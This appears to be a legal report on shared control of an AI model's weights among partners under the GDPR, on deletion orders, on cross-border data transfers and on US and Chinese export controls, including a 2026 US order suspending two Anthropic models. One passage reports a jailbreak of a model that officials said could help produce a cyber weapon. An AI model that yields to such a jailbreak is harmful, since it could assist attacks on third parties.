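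A trustee that writes rules for the biology model, or approves who may put patient data into it, could count as a controller. According to National Law Review, the EDPB's draft guidelines on controllers and processors say that control over one stage of the processing can be enough to make a party a controller. The trustee might therefore be responsible for a use it approved but not for the original training. If it only releases its share when two named officials have signed a form, it decides very little and has a better case for being a processor. The trustee's legal risk therefore increases with the amount of judgement the partners want it to exercise.

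### Shared liability

Joint controllers must tell people the essence of how they have divided their duties. The EDPB says in its *Guidelines 07/2020* that the division should cover security, breach notifications, impact assessments and transfers abroad, among other duties, and recommends recording it in a binding document. Each controller still needs its own legal basis. A public hospital, for example, may rely on its public task, but a provider that shares control with it can't use that basis for its own commercial research.

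The Court said in *Wirtschaftsakademie* that joint responsibility need not be equal. That helps a minor partner when a regulator decides on a fine, but it helps less when a patient claims compensation. Under Article 82, each controller responsible for the damage is liable for all of it. A controller that pays in full can then recover the others' shares. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible.

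Suppose the university and the provider are both partly to blame for a security failure that exposes the training records, and a court awards €500 to each of 1,000 patients. The patients could claim the whole €500,000 from the university. The university would then have to recover the provider's share from the provider, and would bear that loss if the provider had gone bankrupt. A promise by the provider to cover such claims would help only while the provider could pay.

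The risk of liability discourages organisations from sharing control of a model for safety. A small non-profit asked to act as trustee might refuse to hold a share of a dangerous model because it could face claims over data it has never seen. The partners can reduce this risk by keeping personal data out of the training set, insuring the trustee and limiting its decisions to questions that don't involve personal data, such as whether the model passed a safety test.

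### When a patient asks for erasure

Under Article 26(3), a patient can send an erasure request to any of the joint controllers, whatever their contract says. If the request is valid, the hospital can easily delete the training record, but removing the patient's data from the model's weights, if they contain any, is difficult.

When a model's layers are split among partners, no partner can check its own layers for one patient's data, because the effect of that patient's training record may be spread across all the layers. The partners have to run the whole model together to find out whether it reveals anything about the patient. If it does, they may have to retrain it or try to suppress the information, and every partner whose layers change must take part. A regulator is unlikely to accept the university's argument that its layers are meaningless alone, since the partners designed the system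 to combine them.

The partners normally have only a month to reply to a request, so the contract should commit every partner in advance to help with valid requests, instead of putting each one to a new vote. The contract also has to cover backups, because one forgotten set of old shares could be enough to restore the earlier model.

### When a regulator orders deletion

American regulators have required companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models developed with its users' photos. The Commission alleged that Everalbum had misled people about its use of face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had allegedly collected from children without proper parental consent. It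 also paid a $1.5 million penalty.

Each of those orders was aimed at a company that controlled its own models. If an American order made the provider delete its share of the biology model's key, the hospital and the university could still recover the key by combining their shares, 10 and 13. The Commission would need at least one of them to delete its share too, and neither is in the United States. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models accepted that European regulators could, in some cases, order the deletion of a model. But the French regulator would also find it easier to enforce such an order against the hospital than against its foreign partners.

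The rule for using the model determines how many shares have to go:

| Rule | Partners who can use the model together | Partners who must refuse, or delete their shares, to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |

These numbers assume that nobody has kept a full copy. Splitting the layers gives less certainty, because if the provider deletes the last third, the others can't run the model immediately but might be able to train a replacement for that third for less than the cost of the whole model. The first two thirds might also still contain patients' data. An order would have to cover those parts too and forbid the partners from rebuilding the model.

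If hundreds of volunteers in different countries each hold part of a model, a regulator might never identify them all. It would probably do better to pursue the company that coordinates them. If a model's weights are already public, other copies would remain after the developer deleted its own.

### When one partner says no

A three-of-three rule gives every partner a veto. If the provider wants to sell the biology model to an unvetted buyer, the hospital can block the sale. But if the university discovers a way around the model's safeguards, the provider can also block the repair, perhaps because it would make the model slower.

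One partner's veto doesn't excuse the others from their duties under the GDPR. If the provider blocks a valid erasure request, the hospital is still responsible to the patient and may have to stop using the model until the partners resolve the dispute. A three-of-three rule at least lets the hospital stop the model by withholding its share, whereas under a two-of-three rule the provider and the university could keep running it without the hospital.

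The partners can avoid some of this by setting different rules for different actions. They might require all three to approve a release, two to approve a repair or an erasure, and one to order an emergency shutdown. Secret sharing can't enforce these rules by itself, because partners who recover the key can do anything with the weights. The partners would need software, most plausibly running inside an enclave, that holds the key and checks the approvals for each action. They would also need to stop a partner from using the shutdown as a bargaining tool, for example by requiring an independent review within 48 hours.

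### Split processing as a safeguard

Dividing data between parties can also help with one legal problem, the protection of personal data sent abroad. In use case 5 of Recommendations 01/2020, the EDPB accepts split processing as an effective safeguard for such data. The hospital could turn a patient's letter into shares and send them to processors in different countries. They would compute on the shares and return partial results, which the hospital would merge. The EDPB attaches six conditions:

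- Nobody can interpret a part, or connect it with a person, without additional information.
- Each part goes to a separate processor in a different jurisdiction.
- If the processors compute together, none of them learns anything new.
- The method is secure against active adversaries, meaning participants who break the rules of the calculation.
- The controller has analysed the data thoroughly and established that authorities could not identify anyone from the parts, even with other information they may have.
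- There is no evidence that the authorities in those countries work together in a way that would give them all the parts, and no single country's authorities have the power to obtain them all.

Splitting a model's layers fails these conditions if a recipient can reconstruct the letter from the activations. Secret sharing meets them much better, but the faster systems often don't meet the fourth. PUMA and FuseFSS assume "semi-honest" participants, who follow the procedure while trying to learn what they can. Protecting against participants who cheat requires further checks, which slow the computation even more.

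The last condition limits the choice of countries. The United States and Canada have close intelligence ties, so sending one share to the provider and the other to the university would be hard to defend. Using two American cloud companies with servers in different countries could also fail, because American law can require those companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

*The Technical Fix for International Data Transfers* (2023), a critique of the EDPB's draft by the data security company Immuta, argues that split processing does not easily legitimise analysis by the recipient. This seriously limits the usefulness of split processing for the biology model. Use case 5 works for processors that calculate on the hospital's behalf and learn nothing, but the university and the provider want results for their own research. Splitting the input does not protect patients if the university or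 the provider can read results that identify them.

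## Moving data, model weights and model access across borders

The partners in the biology model would have to send patient records, prompts and model weights between France, Canada and the United States, and different laws apply to the data and the weights. The GDPR governs the transfer of patient records and prompts out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Export control law may require a licence to send the weights. People abroad can also use a model, or the chips it runs on, over the internet without the weights or chips being moved. Until 2026, American export law mostly did not regulate this remote access.

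### How personal data may leave the EEA

The simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Data can then go there almost as freely as to another EU country. Without such a decision, the exporter usually signs standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the Commission that bind the recipient to European data protection standards. The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as explicit consent or a legal claim, but they don't suit daily transfers of logs.

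The adequacy decision for Canada covers only organisations subject to the federal privacy law for companies. A Canadian university probably falls outside that law, so the hospital would need the standard clauses to send it patient records.

Under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer happens when a controller or processor covered by the GDPR makes personal data available to another controller or processor outside the EEA. A user in Lyon who types straight into an American company's chatbot is not a controller or processor, so there is no transfer, although the GDPR may still apply to the company. There is a transfer if the company's Irish subsidiary provides the chatbot and passes the chat to its American parent, or if a European hospital sends personal data to an American provider.

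### The EU-US framework after *Latombe*

The EU's Court of Justice has twice annulled an arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States. The second case, *Schrems II* (2020), began with a complaint about Facebook's Irish company sending data to its American parent. The Court annulled the arrangement, called Privacy Shield, because it found that American surveillance law went beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy in court. It upheld the standard contractual clauses, but a contract can't bind a foreign government. The exporter therefore has to examine the law of the destination country and, if that law falls short, either add protection such as encryption or stop the transfer.

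President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It covers only American companies that have certified to the Commerce Department that they comply, so the hospital should check the public list for its provider.

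Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the new review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found enough safeguards against removing the judges at will, and held that a court could review bulk collection afterwards instead of approving it in advance.

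The judgment offers limited reassurance because the General Court assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023. It did not have to decide whether the framework still worked after January 2025, when President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees surveillance. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The appeal doesn't suspend the framework, so certified providers can use it unless the Court of Justice annuls it or the Commission withdraws it.

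A cautious provider also signs the standard clauses, which would remain in force if the framework ended. But they would be much less useful if a president revoked the 2022 order, because exporters rely on the same order when they assess American law.

### TikTok, and safety reviewers in another country

In 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million: €485 million for transferring European users' data to China and €45 million for failing to explain the transfers to users. TikTok had maintained for most of the inquiry that it did not store the data in China, but its staff there could open it remotely, and the Commission treated that access as a transfer. The Commission also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok challenged the decision in court.

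TikTok had used standard contractual clauses, but the regulator found that it had failed to show that the data had protection in China essentially equivalent to that in the EU. TikTok's assessment had identified Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage and intelligence that differed from European standards, but the company had not properly addressed the access those laws might give the authorities. Late in the inquiry, TikTok also disclosed that it had found some European data on servers in China, contrary to what it had said earlier.

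If a provider keeps European chats in Dublin and pays a sister company in Manila to review flagged ones overnight, it transfers a chat to the Philippines whenever a reviewer opens it, even if the reviewer can't download anything. The provider needs standard contractual clauses and an assessment of Philippine law. It also has to tell users about the transfer. The smaller part of TikTok's fine was for a privacy policy that didn't name China or mention remote access from there.

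Whether opening the chat from abroad counts as a transfer can depend on the company structure. Under the EDPB's guidelines, an Irish employee who opens it on a business trip is still part of the same controller, so there is no transfer, though the duty to keep the data secure still applies. A colleague employed by a separate company in the group is a different recipient, so their access can be a transfer.

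The provider could probably avoid much of this by choosing its offices carefully. Teams in Dublin, San Francisco and Tokyo could cover all 24 hours from places with some form of adequacy decision, if the American company is certified. If the provider needs the Manila team, that team could first review chats without names or account details, and Dublin could handle the few cases that need more information. A team in China would be much harder to justify after the TikTok decision, although the regulator didn't rule out every transfer to China.

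### The measures against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, let people in Europe use its chatbot and stored their data in China. When Italy's data protection regulator asked about this in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection regulator asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop transferring German users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for the transfers. The regulator said DeepSeek had not shown that the data had protection in China equivalent to that in the EU. DeepSeek did not comply, so in June the regulator reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act.

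This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's guidelines if users send their chats directly to a company in China, because no controller or processor exports the chats. But that may make little practical difference, because DeepSeek still has to keep the data secure and process it lawfully, and a regulator can object to access by the Chinese state on those grounds.

A South Korean investigation was more relevant to the use of prompts for safety. DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, and said it used the service partly to improve security. The Korean regulator found that sending the text of the prompts was unnecessary, so the security purpose did not justify it. DeepSeek stopped sending the text in April 2025.

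### The American rule on bulk data

The United States now restricts some data transfers too, but to protect national security. The Justice Department's bulk-data rule took effect in April 2025, with further duties from that October. It covers transactions that give sensitive data about Americans to people or companies linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For most data, the rule applies only above a threshold, counted over 12 months:

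| Data about people in the United States | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Certain other biological data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Certain combinations of identifiers, such as a name with a network address | More than 100,000 people |

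Suppose an American provider hires a company in Shanghai to review 300 flagged chats a day, each from a different American and showing a name and network address. The provider would pass the threshold for personal identifiers in about 11 months. If 30 of each day's chats mentioned the user's illness, it would pass the health threshold at about the same time. If it gave the reviewers search access to the whole log, it could exceed both thresholds on the first day.

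The rule allows contracts with suppliers and employees if the provider follows security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which are meant to stop those people from reading usable data. Reviewers who can't read the chats are of little use, so in practice the provider should hire them elsewhere. The rule generally forbids selling the data or sharing human genomes, whatever security is in place.

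The bulk-data rule applies even if users consent, and it has no general exemption for misuse detection. It also classifies people differently than the export order Anthropic received in 2026 did. The rule treats a Chinese citizen living in California as a U.S. person, but the export order would have barred that person from using the model unless they were a permanent resident.

### Sending weights to foreign evaluators

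The American export control list briefly included the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which added them, would have required a licence to send them to most countries, with an exception for many recipients in close allies such as the UK and France. Cloud companies were to ask customers who trained a model whether they intended to export it, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

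Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began to withdraw it on 13 May 2025, two days before its main duties were due to start, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed it, according to the same law firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

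American law can still require an export licence for unpublished weights because of who receives them or what the recipient will use them for. It restricts exports to companies on a government blacklist, to embargoed countries, and for uses such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The regulations generally don't cover weights that anyone can download.

A British laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities would not normally need an American licence to receive weights. The provider still has to check the laboratory and its staff. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, can be a "deemed export" to that person's country. If the weights contain personal data, European data transfer rules can also apply.

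The Commerce Department can change this position overnight by writing to a company to say that it now needs a licence. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration has not published its framework for releasing advanced models, and that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. One foreign government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, was among those who tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

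China has gone further towards controlling models by category. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

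European evaluators could still query a restricted Chinese model over the internet, and could download one whose weights are already public. Tests that examine a model's internals or retrain it require its weights, and evaluators would probably need a Chinese licence to get any that are unpublished. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

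### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued an export control order requiring it to block all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

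The government was worried that a jailbreak of Fable 5 could help someone carry out a cyberattack. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown, which also reached Americans, because Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality. Anthropic gave a similar explanation, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*, and also pointed out that the order had taken effect immediately. With three months' notice, the company might have found a narrower solution.

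Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that cutting off everybody might also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since it made the order far more visible. But establishing users' citizenship was a real practical problem, because a network address shows only roughly where someone is and few users had shown Anthropic any identity document.

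Checking passports would not have been enough to apply the order precisely, because it did not cover permanent residents of the United States. A French programmer in Boston could keep access with a green card but not with a work visa. Anthropic would have needed to know every user's citizenship and many users' immigration status. Geoffrey Mattson, whose company sells identity security, told Willing (2026), for *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, that a complete shutdown was the only option because providers don't know who is using their models. He expects providers to adopt checks like those banks use.

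The government's first concession avoided the need for such checks. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic could then verify a few organisations and rely on them to know their own staff. On 30 June the Department removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

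Anthropic had defended its safeguards partly by citing the 30-day logs, which it said helped it study and stop jailbreaks. Export control can therefore give a provider another reason to keep prompts, even when no order requires it.

### Whether using a model is an export

If using a model counts as an export, a provider may need to know the nationality of all its users. If only receiving the weights counts, it needs to know the nationality of a much smaller group, mainly its own engineers and outside evaluators.

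The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the June order had a sound legal basis. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A person who types a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules and had said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology was not a release.

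The best reply is that enough access might transfer some of the technology itself through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on its answers. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule does not cover giving a foreign national in the United States a finished piece of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

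Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That theory would fit a dangerous answer better than a recipe. But it would support filtering such answers, and would support banning every foreign user only if the filters didn't work. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

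A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. The Department withdrew the order a week later, so the case may never settle the question. The withdrawal does not prevent another order.

### Renting chips from abroad

The government has been clearer about remote use of chips. Its export agency had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Egan and Heim had described this loophole for Chinese companies.

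The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that position. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop.

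"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The customer in the earlier example used far more, 25,000 chips, to train one of the largest models. Operators must add together the processing performance of data centres that they run as a single linked system.

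Suppose a data centre near Marseille rents 400 H100s to each of two companies, one registered in Dubai and the other in Paris. Neither company reaches the licensing limit alone. If both have Chinese parents, the data centre probably needs a licence, because the limit applies to the total it supplies to Chinese-owned companies, which is 800 chips. It therefore has to ask even fairly small customers who owns them.

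A data centre also has to keep checking who owns its customers, because the rule still applies if it bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts to supply a Chinese-owned one. Morrison Foerster adds that the duty can fall on whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already supplied Chinese-owned customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

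American export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. In its general guidance, the export agency tells companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information they would normally receive. The new rule goes further and requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

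A separate rule of January 2026 goes further for some chips sold to China. The buyer must have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are there (Bureau of Industry and Security).

None of this clearly covers an ordinary customer of a finished model. The software firm sends prompts and gets answers, but doesn't choose what runs on the chips. However, the rule's wording includes indirect access to computing power, so a provider that dedicates hundreds of chips to one Chinese-owned customer may not be exempt.

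### Data that one law wants and another restricts

For business customers, the conflict with the GDPR is usually manageable, because a company's name, headquarters and parent are mostly not personal data. Details about the people who own the company are personal data, and European law makes some of these details harder to obtain. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' owners, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. People with a legitimate interest can still get access, but it isn't clear that complying with an American chip rule gives the Marseille data centre such an interest.

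The data centre also needs a legal basis for keeping what it finds. American export rules generally require companies to keep their records for five years. Since an American rule doesn't count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, the data centre has to rely on its legitimate interest in avoiding American penalties. It has a good case for keeping the name of a controlling shareholder, but would have trouble justifying copies of every director's passport.

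Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a demand from American officials for the records is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty between the countries involved, though a transfer may still be lawful on other grounds. Before any request arrives, a data centre should decide which records it can send and on what ground.

Nationality checks on ordinary users are much harder to defend. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to check AI users' nationality. A provider that checked every user could respond to another order without cutting off Americans. But no such order has applied to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 since 30 June, and the GDPR requires a present need for the data. Collecting the nationality of millions of Europeans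 in case a government asks for it would probably breach the data minimisation principle.

The provider could reasonably wait for an order and then use the least information it needs. To block every user who appears to be in Europe, it needs only their approximate location. This would also block Americans there, but the provider wouldn't have to check other users' passports. Location wouldn't help inside the United States, where most users are citizens, so the provider would have to check users' status or rely on organisations to vouch for their staff, as Anthropic did with the approved list for Mythos 5.

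Employees have protection against excessive checks in the United States too. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that it had discriminated against permanent residents by asking them for unnecessary documents, including foreign passports, while trying to comply with export law. A provider that wants to know which of its safety researchers may handle controlled weights should therefore keep that question separate from hiring and ask for no more proof than the export rules require.

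### What encryption changes

If the hospital encrypts personal data before sending it abroad, the transfer still takes place, so the transfer rules still apply. Encryption can be the extra protection that *Schrems II* requires, as with the encrypted backup that the EDPB accepts.

Under section 734.18 of the US export regulations, sending or storing properly encrypted technology is not an export. A provider could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in France without a licence, as long as the storage company didn't get the key. But it can't run the model there without decrypting the weights. Under section 734.19, giving an evaluator the key may need the same permission as giving them the weights, if the provider knows the key will unlock them.

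The bulk-data rule counts encrypted, anonymised and pseudonymised data towards its thresholds. It therefore still covers a provider that stores the encrypted health records of 20,000 Americans on a Chinese company's servers. Encryption can only help the provider meet the security requirements that make some arrangements of this kind lawful.

| Law | Effect of encryption | Conditions | What still needs permission or another safeguard |
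|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR transfer rules, with EDPB Recommendations 01/2020 | It can be an effective safeguard, but the transfer rules still apply | Strong encryption, with the keys held only by the exporter or by a trusted body in the EEA or a country with adequate protection | Any service abroad that must read the data |
| US export regulations, 15 CFR 734.18 | Sending or storing the technology is not an export | Unclassified technology, end-to-end encryption to a recognised or equally effective standard, no key for third parties, and no intentional storage in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo | Decryption abroad, or handing over the key, if sending the technology itself would need a licence |
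| US bulk-data rule, 28 CFR 202.206 | No exemption, because encrypted data count towards the thresholds | None that would take the data outside the rule | Supplier, employment and investment agreements must meet the security requirements, which can include encryption, and sales of the data remain generally prohibited |
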